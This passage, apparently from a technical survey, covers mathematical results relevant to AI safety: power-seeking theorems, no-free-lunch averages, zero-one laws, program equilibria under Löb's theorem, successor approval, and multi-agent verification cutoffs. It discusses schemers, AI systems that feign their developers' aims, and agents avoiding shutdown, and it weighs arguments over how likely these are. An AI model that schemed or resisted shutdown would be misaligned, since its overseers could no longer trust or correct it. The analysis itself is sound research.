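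In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learning algorithm that can't find its way out of the first room will stay there whatever the rewards are. A better algorithm may stay for a key but leave if the key's reward is swapped with that of a sword in another room. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. Their theorem requires only a finite number of things to permute, such as the rewards for four kinds of item, so the environment itself need not be finite. However, they didn't see how to apply the theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

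### What the permutations leave out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had nine states, in which the agent did nothing but count sheep, one of them would have the highest reward in nine out of every twelve permutations. The three-quarters majority for staying out of shutdown would become a three-quarters majority for entering Dreamland. If real agents would behave this way, designers have an easy fix. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour. Even in a finite model, that number depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes.

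Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Someone might prefer helping an old lady across the street to robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Most permutations of this person's values favour a crime, and adding more possible crimes to the list increases that majority without making the person more dangerous. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every permutation equal weight and that designers try to choose good reward functions, but they reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad argues that even if finding one is hard, an agent that avoids shutdown may want to save the whales, so showing that it would disempower humanity requires a further argument.

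In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replaces the count with a probability distribution over utility functions on a finite set of outcomes. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike and rule out no region of utility functions. If one choice leaves open every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to take it. But many pairs of choices can't be ranked this way. With ten outcomes, for example, an agent might have to choose between ruling one out, which leaves the other nine equally likely, and making one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

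| Choice | Expected utility if one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.11 |
| Make one outcome three times as likely | 0.92 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please should rule out the one bad outcome, and an agent that is hard to please should make the one good outcome more likely. This holds whichever outcome is the exception, so all permutations of an easy-to-please agent's goal favor the first strategy, and all permutations of a hard-to-please agent's goal favor the second. Symmetry can't show what most agents would do here, because it doesn't determine how common each kind is. Tarsney concludes that power is a useful predictor mainly for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal.

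In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also selects desires at random, and finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's own desires. Gallow has said that the natural objection is to how the probabilities are spread over desires, and has asked objectors to say which distribution they would use. It seems right to ask the same of anyone who makes a claim about "most goals".

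### Averages over all search problems

The no-free-lunch theorem relies on the same kind of symmetry. David Wolpert and William Macready originally proved it for searches through a finite set of points, where each point has one of finitely many values. They showed that all search methods that never check a point twice perform equally well on average over all possible assignments of values.

Suppose there are three points, each with a value of 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a 1. There are eight possible assignments of values. Whatever order a method checks the points in, and even if it uses earlier values to choose the next point, it finds a 1 on the first check in four assignments, on the second in two, on the third in one, and never in the remaining one. The method and the sequence of values it finds together determine which point had which value, so the eight assignments give each method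 all eight possible sequences, once each.

The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of equally likely assignments. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, explain that it holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that rearranging any member's values among the points always gives another member. Suppose the values never decrease from left to right, so the only possibilities are 000, 001, 011 and 111. This set isn't closed, since it contains 001 but not 010. The first check finds a 1 in three of the four cases if it is at the right-hand point, but in only one if it is at the left-hand point.

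Igel and Toussaint argue that the sets of problems that arise in practice are unlikely to be closed. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* addresses how likely a randomly chosen set is to be closed. With three points and two values, 0 and 1, a closed set that contains one assignment must contain every other assignment with the same number of 1s, so only 16 of the 256 possible sets are closed. With ten points, only 2¹¹ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets are closed.

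The theorem extends to infinitely many points only under some probability measures. If a fair coin flip decides the value at each whole number, every method gets a series of fair coin flips, so none has an advantage. But if exactly one whole number has the value 1, the set of possible assignments is closed under permutation, yet no distribution makes them all equally likely. Any distribution over them makes some numbers more likely than others to have the value 1, so it helps to start with the most likely number.

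Researchers have disagreed about whether a no-free-lunch theorem holds on continuous domains, such as all the points on a line. Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, report that Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud showed there is typically no such theorem. Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, replies that a no-free-lunch theorem holds on any domain for sets of functions closed under permutation, and that Auger and Teytaud got a different answer because they required the functions to be measurable. For a measurable function on a line segment, the set of points where its value exceeds any given level has a well-defined length. For example, a function might be 1 on the left half of the segment and 0 on the right. Some permutations of the points scatter the 1s over a set with no well-defined length. The permuted function then isn't measurable,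 so the set of measurable functions isn't closed under permutation.

The two results are compatible because they are about different sets of functions. Averaging performance using ordinary probability usually requires measurable functions, so the theorem usually doesn't apply to such averages.

### Almost all finite structures

For first-order sentences, what is true of most large finite structures transfers to an infinite one. By the zero–one law, if the vocabulary has only relations, the share of n-object structures in which a given sentence is true approaches 0 or 1 as n grows. It approaches 1 if and only if the sentence is true in one particular infinite structure. According to *Zero-one laws for provability logic* (2021), Glebskii and colleagues proved the law in the late 1960s, and Fagin later proved it independently.

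The proof is easiest to follow for graphs, where lines join some pairs of points. Choosing a graph on n numbered points at random amounts to tossing a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to join it. *Are Large Random Graphs Always Safe to Hide?* (2025) bases its proof on "extension axioms". The axiom for two points holds if, for any two points A and B, some other point is joined to both, another to neither, another to A but not B, and another to B but not A. There is a similar axiom for every number of points.

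1. Each axiom is true in almost all large finite graphs. For a given pair of points and a given pattern, each other point fits with probability 1/4, so none fits with probability (3/4)ⁿ⁻². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and four patterns, so the axiom for two points fails with probability at most 2n(n − 1)(3/4)ⁿ⁻². This is about 0.5% for 50 points and 1 in 90 million for 100.
2. Only one countably infinite graph satisfies all the axioms, apart from changes of label. Given two such graphs, we can match their points one at a time, taking the next unmatched point from each graph in turn, because an axiom always supplies a suitable partner. This graph is known as the random graph.
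3. Suppose a sentence is true in the random graph. If the axioms didn't imply it, some countable graph would satisfy them all and make the sentence false, but the random graph is the only candidate. So the axioms do imply it, and by compactness finitely many of them are enough. Almost all large finite graphs satisfy those axioms, and therefore the sentence.
4. If a sentence is false in the random graph, the same argument applies to its negation.

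*Asymptotic probabilities of extension properties and random l-colourable structures* (2012) notes that extension axioms hold in almost all large finite structures for any finite vocabulary of relations, not only for graphs.

The proof also gives an algorithm for deciding whether a first-order sentence is true in almost all large finite structures. Either the sentence or its negation follows from the axioms, so searching for a proof of each will eventually find one. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows, however, that no algorithm can decide whether a sentence is true in all finite structures.

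The law fails if the vocabulary includes functions. For example, if a next-state function sends each of n states to a random state, the probability that no state leads to itself is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches about 0.37 rather than 0 or 1. The law also fails for some claims that aren't first-order, such as "the number of states is even". But Kolaitis and Vardi extended it to a logic that can define sets recursively, so the law covers claims that a bad state can be reached.

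The meaning of "almost all" also depends on how one chooses a structure at random. *A Geometric Zero-One Law* (2007) distinguishes two methods. The first gives equal probability to every structure with numbered objects, while the second counts structures that differ only in their numbering as one and gives each of the resulting structures equal probability. Three points can form eight numbered graphs but only four shapes, so the graph with no lines has probability 1/8 under the first method and 1/4 under the second. A zero–one law holds for both methods.

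More seriously, the environments that matter may all be exceptions. In almost all large finite graphs, any two points are at most two steps apart, which isn't true of most buildings or road networks. Similarly, every finite strict order has a state with nothing better, but almost all large finite structures with an arbitrary "better than" relation have no such state. Strict orders make up a share of those structures that approaches zero as size grows. They obey a zero–one law of their own, but restricting structures to those that satisfy an assumption doesn't always produce such a law. In *First order complexity of finite random structures*, Demin and Zhukovskii (2024) prove that when random graphs must satisfy a given first-order sentence, no algorithm can list exactly the sentences for which the law still holds.

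### Counting possible schemers

A schemer is an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. One argument for expecting schemers is that a schemer could have almost any goal, but a non-schemer's goals must be benign, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

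Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the counting argument because a similar count would predict that neural networks always fail on new data, when in practice they often generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and go wrong elsewhere than fit it and generalise well. Some people who replied agreed that a strict count is weak, because it assumes all goals are equally likely, but still gave some weight to a vaguer version, on which so many kinds of goal would lead to scheming that training might well produce one of them. Another reply was that researchers had already found ways to make networks generalise, so this success is a poor guide to a problem nobody has solved yet.

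This dispute would remain even if everything were finite. A network whose parameters have fixed precision has finitely many possible settings, but one can count settings, behaviours or goals. Suppose 900 settings produce a single honest behaviour, and two scheming behaviours are produced by 50 settings each. Two thirds of the behaviours are scheming, but only a tenth of the settings produce them. Training needn't select settings or behaviours with equal probability, since it starts from particular settings and changes them in response to particular data. Both counts could therefore be correct whether training produced a schemer nearly every time or almost never.

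## Agents that act on what they can prove

When two programs read each other's code and act on proofs of any length, a finite calculation can predict what a large class of them will do. Limiting the proofs' length often doesn't change the outcome if the limit is high enough. A chain of agents that each approve the next can have any finite length, but in an endless chain the agents must either trust less or believe something false.

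### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the section on memory, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4. In a single round, each does better by defecting.

Now suppose each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two players who submit CliqueBot both earn 3. Neither could gain by submitting something else, since any other program would face defection and earn at most 1. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz named such a pair a program equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy of the code makes both programs defect.

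*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. PA can express claims about programs and proofs because numbers can encode both. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

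Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A, where □A is the arithmetical sentence "PA proves A".

The sentence □A → A means "if PA proves A, then A is true", which anyone who trusts PA would accept for every A. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove □A → A only for sentences A that it can prove. If A is a contradiction, □A → A amounts to "PA is consistent", so Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

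The proof that two FairBots cooperate is short. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. From the programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each. So PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program therefore has the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

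FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

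Without the test against a third program, an agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Suppose the agent's choice depends only on what PA proves about how its opponent treats it. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, so the agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

### Working out the outcome on a finite chain

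A modal agent chooses based only on what is provable about how its opponent treats it or simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't, because it can treat two opponents differently even if they always behave identically.

One can find out what two modal agents do by evaluating their formulas in a Kripke model whose worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with links from each world to all lower ones. □A is true at a world if A is true at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every □A is true there.

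In world 0, PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't. In world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2, which adds the consistency of PA+1 as an axiom, isn't. All these theories are actually consistent, so the agents' real choices are the ones they settle on as the world number rises. The table shows the first-named agent's choice, C for cooperate or D for defect.

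| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

At world 0, "PA proves that my opponent cooperates" is true whoever the opponent is, so FairBot cooperates. At world 1, the statement is true if the opponent cooperates at world 0. Another FairBot cooperates at world 0, so both cooperate at world 1, and by the same reasoning at every higher world. DefectBot defects at world 0, so FairBot defects against it at world 1 and every higher world.

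The chain also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. "PA+1 proves A" is true at a world if A is true at every lower world except world 0. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, so PrudentBot's test has to leave that world out. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, it would defect against FairBot from world 1 upwards.

A statement of the form □A that is false at one world is false at every higher world, because the counterexample still lies below. If the two agents' formulas contain b such statements, counting those about third parties, the pattern of their truth values can therefore change at most b times. Once the pattern is the same at two neighbouring worlds, it never changes again, so the outcome at world b is always the real one. Checking b + 1 worlds is enough to decide a match between modal agents, even though no algorithm can decide in general whether PA proves a given sentence.

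No fixed number of worlds is enough for all agents. Barasz and colleagues define WaitFairBot(K), which cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. On the chain, PA+K is consistent only at worlds above K. WaitFairBot(10) therefore defects against CooperateBot at worlds 0 to 10 and cooperates from world 11 upwards, so checking only the worlds up to 10 would give the wrong prediction.

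Barasz and colleagues also state, without a full proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot(K) once K is large enough. Suppose the agent's choice against DefectBot has settled on defection before world K. At world K, the agent's choice depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds. WaitFairBot(K) defects at all of those worlds, so the agent defects, as it would against DefectBot. WaitFairBot(K) cooperates at a world above K only if its opponent cooperates at world K and at every world in between. Because the agent defects at world K, WaitFairBot(K) never cooperates, and the agent keeps defecting.

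### When the proofs must be short

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that FairBot isn't strictly a program, because no algorithm can always tell whether a proof exists. A real version has to limit its search, so FairBot(k) checks every proof of up to k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates.

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves that two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate if k is large enough. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most expected the proof searches to run out and both programs to defect.

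The proof uses a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k symbols". Suppose the axioms prove, for all k at once, that □ₖp(k) implies p(k). Then the axioms prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. (Critch's version also allows search limits that grow more slowly than k, within bounds.) Now let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". If this has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot(k) finds the proof and cooperates. So the condition is met, and the copies cooperate for every k above the threshold.

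To prove the bounded theorem, Critch constructs a sentence S(k) that means "if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k.

1. Suppose S(k) has a proof that short. Then a somewhat longer proof shows that it does. Combining the two gives a proof of p(k), which is shorter than k symbols if k is large.
2. By assumption, p(k) is then true. So if S(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). But that is exactly what S(k) means, so this argument is a proof of S(k) for all large k.
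3. The general proof in step 2 has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. For large k the total is less than g(k). So S(k) does have a proof that short, and p(k) follows.

Step 3 requires proofs to write numbers in a compact notation such as binary, in which a million takes 20 digits. Step 1 requires that proving a proof exists not take a vastly longer proof than the original. Critch expected the length of this second proof to grow in proportion to the length of the original in systems designed for easy checking. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a concrete system, it grows at most like a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because step 1 applies only to proofs whose length is around a power of log k.

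"Large enough" therefore means above a threshold. The theorem shows that one exists for the given programs and proof system, but doesn't give its value. The threshold could be very large, since even ignoring all constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². FairBots might cooperate with far smaller limits, but a proof that relies on the degree-16 bound can't guarantee it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific agents, then tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

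Critch proves that two agents of this kind also cooperate when their code and limits differ, provided both limits are above some threshold and each agent allows extra symbols for opponents with long code. But the threshold depends on the pair. For any fixed k there are only finitely many proofs of up to k symbols, so they can't cover all of the infinitely many programs that would cooperate with FairBot(k).

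Simulation is another way to make the search end. Oesterheld describes a program that cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability one. With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 20 calls, but its length has no maximum. Oesterheld proves that this program also cooperates with FairBot. A player who submits DefectBot against Oesterheld's program expects a payoff of 1 + 3ε, so cooperating is at least as good whenever ε is at most 2/3.

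### What a computer has checked

Duclaux and colleagues formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI systems wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The concrete proof system is PA with two extra constants, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. The axiom does not specify which is which.

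FairBot(k) appears there as DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. By Löb's theorem, two copies of CupodBot both defect when k is large, because a proof of their defection would make them defect.

What DupocBot and CupodBot do when they meet was an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solve it by symmetry:

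1. Swapping the two constants throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, because the axioms treat the constants alike.
2. Swapping them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and the reverse. If every action in the match is swapped, each program therefore does what the other one did before, only with the opposite action.
3. The swapped match has the same two programs, so in the original match they must have chosen opposite actions.
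4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This argument holds for every k. Versions of the bots with unlimited search give the same result, because on the chain of worlds DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates from world 1 upwards.

Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program with itself. The other nine depend on whether one program can prove, within its limit of k symbols, that another program's search of up to k symbols fails. For example, CupodTrollBot defects if it proves that its opponent is CupodBot and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, its search for such a proof fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates in return if it can prove within k symbols that this search fails, and otherwise defects.

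For each n, the system can prove that no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols, because there are finitely many proofs to check. The shortest proof of this statement has at least n^ε symbols for some positive ε, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. A proof that any of the nine searches succeeds would settle this.

If both of PrudentBot's searches have the same large limit k, two copies both cooperate if the required proof fits within k and both defect if it doesn't. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. FairBot's cooperation with itself transfers to every sufficiently high limit, but PrudentBot's may need a higher limit for the second search, to stand in for the stronger theory PA+1.

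The formalisation also corrected a published error. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had stated that DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID actually defects against every opponent when k is large. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because its first half would be false, and so would make DIMCID defect. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID defects.

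### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider an agent with a safe default action. The agent does something else only if it has a proof in some theory T that the alternative is at least as good. One alternative is to replace itself with a successor that works the same way.

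To approve the successor, the agent would like to argue as follows. The successor will depart from its default only if it has a proof that doing so is at least as good. Whatever it proves is true, so its choice will be at least as good as its default.

The second step requires T to prove that the successor's theory is sound, meaning that everything the theory proves is true. If the successor also uses T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove "if T proves that this action is at least as good as the default, then it is" only if T already proves that the action is at least as good as the default. An agent using T could therefore trust its successor about every action only if T proved that no action is worse than the default. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

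Fallenstein and Soares show that Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself once it proves that rewriting is better than carrying on, can't prove that a successor with the same theory is reliable. It also can't prove that a rewrite would be better than carrying on, because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent and that the unmodified program might find a bogus proof that happens to permit the best possible action.

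The simplest repair is for each agent to use a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that T₀ is sound, let T₂ add that T₁ is sound, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another in this way. A designer who wants a million rewrites can start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but every starting number allows only finitely many rewrites.

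### The procrastination paradox

An endless chain of trust can fail in a different way, by postponing a goal forever. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave the decision to its successor, which has the same goal. The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. If it trusts the successor's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button either way, so it doesn't press it now. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

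This agent waits because it has proved that someone will act, although no one will. Unlike the agent in the earlier stopping example, it gains nothing by waiting.

An agent that uses ZFC avoids the paradox. It can't prove that its successor's proofs are reliable, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a solution to the Löbian obstacle may bring the paradox back.

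If all the agents use a single theory that proves its own soundness, that theory is inconsistent, but an endless sequence of different theories can be consistent even if each proves the next one sound. Suppose an algorithm lists such a sequence, and the agent at step n uses the nth theory and waits if that theory proves that a later agent will press the button. By the argument above, every theory in the sequence proves this, so every agent waits and nobody presses the button, which makes the proven statements false. The theories in such a sequence therefore cannot all be sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a sequence of this kind whose theories are consistent but, as Fallenstein later noted, unsound.

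A consistent theory can prove this falsehood because of non-standard models. The first theory proves that someone will press the button. It also proves, for each numbered step 0, 1, 2 and so on, that nobody presses it then, because each agent's decision to wait can be checked. Every finite part of this list is compatible with someone pressing the button later. So, as with the shutdown requirements in the section on first-order claims, compactness gives a model of the whole list, in which someone presses the button after all the numbered steps. ProofWiki's *Existence of Non-Standard Models of Arithmetic* uses the same argument to show that PA has models with a number larger than 0, 1, 2 and so on. A theory is consistent if it has any model, but a designer needs the theory to be true of the ordinary steps.

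### Repairs and their costs

A chain of sound theories can be endless if each agent trusts its successor only about certain things. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) defines theory n as PA plus the axiom "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then theory n + 1 is consistent". PA can check the condition for any particular n. So if ZFC is consistent, each theory proves that the next is consistent, and all of them are sound.

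PA can't prove this for all n at once, because it can't rule out a contradiction in ZFC. If the number N encoded the first such contradiction, theory N would be equivalent to PA, theory N − 1 to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on down to theory 0. The sequence would then be a countdown with N steps. In a non-standard model, N can be larger than every ordinary number, so the countdown doesn't end after any ordinary number of steps.

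An agent that proves the next theory consistent can trust it about claims that something never happens. If "the world is never destroyed" were false, the world would be destroyed at some particular step, and in a computable world the next theory could prove this by calculation. If it also proved that the world is never destroyed, it would be inconsistent. This argument doesn't work for "someone will press the button", because no single step would refute that claim. The repair therefore permits endless rewrites by an agent whose goal is to avoid something, but not by one that has to bring something about at an unspecified time.

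Fallenstein and Soares extend the repair to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. After any finite number of steps, the remaining rewards can add at most a known amount. The statement "This action is at least as good as the default" is therefore equivalent to a claim about every finite number of steps, and a calculation can check the claim for each number. The extension requires that the agent discount the future and that its rewards and discount factors be computable.

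Another approach limits what the successor can do. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the successor may think but not act, so the first agent has to approve only particular conclusions rather than vouch for every judgement the successor might make. The formal system does this with a notion of "assertible" statements. A possible drawback is that a self-modifying agent would be unable to change some parts of its code.

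Some repairs replace proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes Paul Christiano's proposal for an agent that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. According to Fallenstein and Soares, this proposal runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when expected-utility maximisers would keep their own design. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers an estimator that revises its guesses in response to incomplete arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to stop such an estimator from trusting itself, but the paper adds that one would need a much clearer picture of how the estimator would work.

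One can also weaken the logic itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S5, become inconsistent if agents can form self-referential sentences. Löb's theorem follows if an agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything the logic proves. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency, but they make weaker assumptions about what agents know and believe.

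## From a few agents to any number

A test with a few identical agents shows what will happen with any larger number if the few can do everything relevant that a larger group could do. One or two agents are provably enough for some kinds of agent, but for other kinds no algorithm can determine how many are enough.

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) describes a robot cannon that guards a target with two approach paths. The cannon blocks one path with an electromagnetic pulse and fires at the other whenever a robot appears there. Every shot destroys at least one robot. A lone attacker can never reach the target, but if two advance together, one may survive the shot and get through. A designer who tested the cannon against only one robot would therefore wrongly conclude that the target is safe.

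With any given number of robots, this system has finitely many states, so a computer can in principle check them all. But the designer wants to know about every number of robots, which means checking infinitely many finite systems. Computer scientists call this parameterised verification.

### Cutoffs

A number c is a cutoff for a property if the property holds with c agents exactly when it holds with every number of agents from c up. A cutoff always exists, because if the property fails with some number of agents, that number is a cutoff, and if it never fails, every number is one. The difficulty is finding a cutoff without already knowing whether the property ever fails.

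*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) solves this for agents that all run the same finite-state program and act either one at a time or all at once. The cutoff is the number of different agents that the property mentions. It is one for "No robot leaves its goal region after entering it" and two for "When a robot halts, it knows that any other robot is in its goal region."

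The proof shows that a small group and a large group can imitate each other. Suppose the property mentions robots 1 and 2, and the large group has 100 robots.

1. Take anything that can happen with 100 robots and delete robots 3 to 100. When a deleted robot would have acted alone, the other two do nothing. When all 100 would have acted together, the two still can. Robots 1 and 2 therefore behave as before.
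2. Take anything that can happen with two robots and add 98 that copy robot 1. Whenever robot 1 acts alone, each of them takes the same action straight afterwards. They are then ready whenever all the robots have to act together, so robots 1 and 2 again behave as before.
3. The two groups therefore allow the same behaviour by robots 1 and 2. Because the robots are identical, this is also true of any other pair.

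Copying takes extra steps, so the property can't refer to "the next step". Copying also lets a second agent reach any state the first one reaches, so these agents can't ensure that only one of them ever holds a key.

In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's test, each robot moves along its own track and halts when its position sensor, which may be off by one, reads 3 or more. The goal region is positions 2 to 4. They checked the property about two robots in groups of several sizes.

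| Robots | States | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | 1.26 × 10²⁷ | 18 seconds |
| 60 | 3.59 × 10⁵⁷ | 868 seconds |
| 90 | Unknown | Unfinished after an hour |

The result in the first row, combined with the cutoff theorem, proves the property for every group of two or more agents. Without the theorem, the results in the other rows prove it only for groups of 30 and 60.

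### A failure that needs sixteen agents

A cutoff can be much larger than the number of agents a property mentions. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) gives an abstract example that can be pictured as agents moving between rooms. All the agents start together. One becomes the courier and enters the first of three rooms arranged in a circle, while the others enter the first of five rooms in another circle. Whenever a non-courier gives a signal, it leaves for good and every remaining agent moves on by one room. A failure occurs if a non-courier gives a special final signal from room 5 of its circle while the courier is in room 3 of the other.

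With 16 agents, the others reach room 5 three times before they run out:

| Signals so far | Courier's room | Others' room | Others remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 14 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The failure needs at least 16 agents: the courier, 14 to give the ordinary signals and one to give the final signal. Tests with up to 15 agents therefore all pass, and the failure is possible with any larger number. If the circles have p and q rooms, where p and q have no common factor, the failure needs at least pq + 1 agents. With 99 and 100 rooms that is 9,901 agents, although each agent's program has only about 200 states.

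An algorithm can find this failure by working backwards from it, without testing each number of agents in turn. Just before the failure, a courier must be in room 3 and a second agent in room 5. One move earlier, a courier must be in room 2, a second agent in room 4, and a third agent must be present to give the signal. Each earlier move adds one more agent, until the search reaches 16 agents in the starting position.

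*Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) explains why a search for crowds that can lead to a failure always ends when agents communicate by broadcast, where every agent hears every message. Extra agents never prevent a broadcast, so the algorithm only has to record the smallest crowds from which the failure can follow. It can't keep finding new ones forever, because any infinite list of crowds includes one with at least as many agents in every state as an earlier crowd.

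The search may still take far too long. In the worst case, its running time grows faster than any primitive recursive function of the program's size, including a tower of exponentials as tall as the program is long. Jaber and colleagues conclude that cutoffs for broadcast systems can grow this fast too, and cutoffs that large are useless for testing.

### Identities, leaders and messages

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable. Esparza sketches a short proof in which the agents form a row and each one simulates one cell of a Turing machine's tape. Each agent stores the cell's symbol, whether the machine's head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state, and it exchanges messages with its neighbours. If the machine halts, it has used finitely many cells, so a long enough row reaches the halting state; otherwise no row reaches it. An algorithm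 that could always calculate a cutoff would therefore solve the halting problem, because checking a single finite system would then show whether the machine halts.

These agents need identities, because each has to know who its neighbours are. For agents without identities, the difficulty depends on how they communicate. The table covers whether any agent can reach a bad state, for any group size.

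| Communication | Who is sure to receive a message? | Can identical agents produce a leader? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Everyone | Yes | Decidable, but can take longer than any primitive recursive function |
| Shared memory with locks | At least one agent | Yes | Memory exponential in the program's size |
| Meetings in pairs | The other agent in the meeting | No | Polynomial time |
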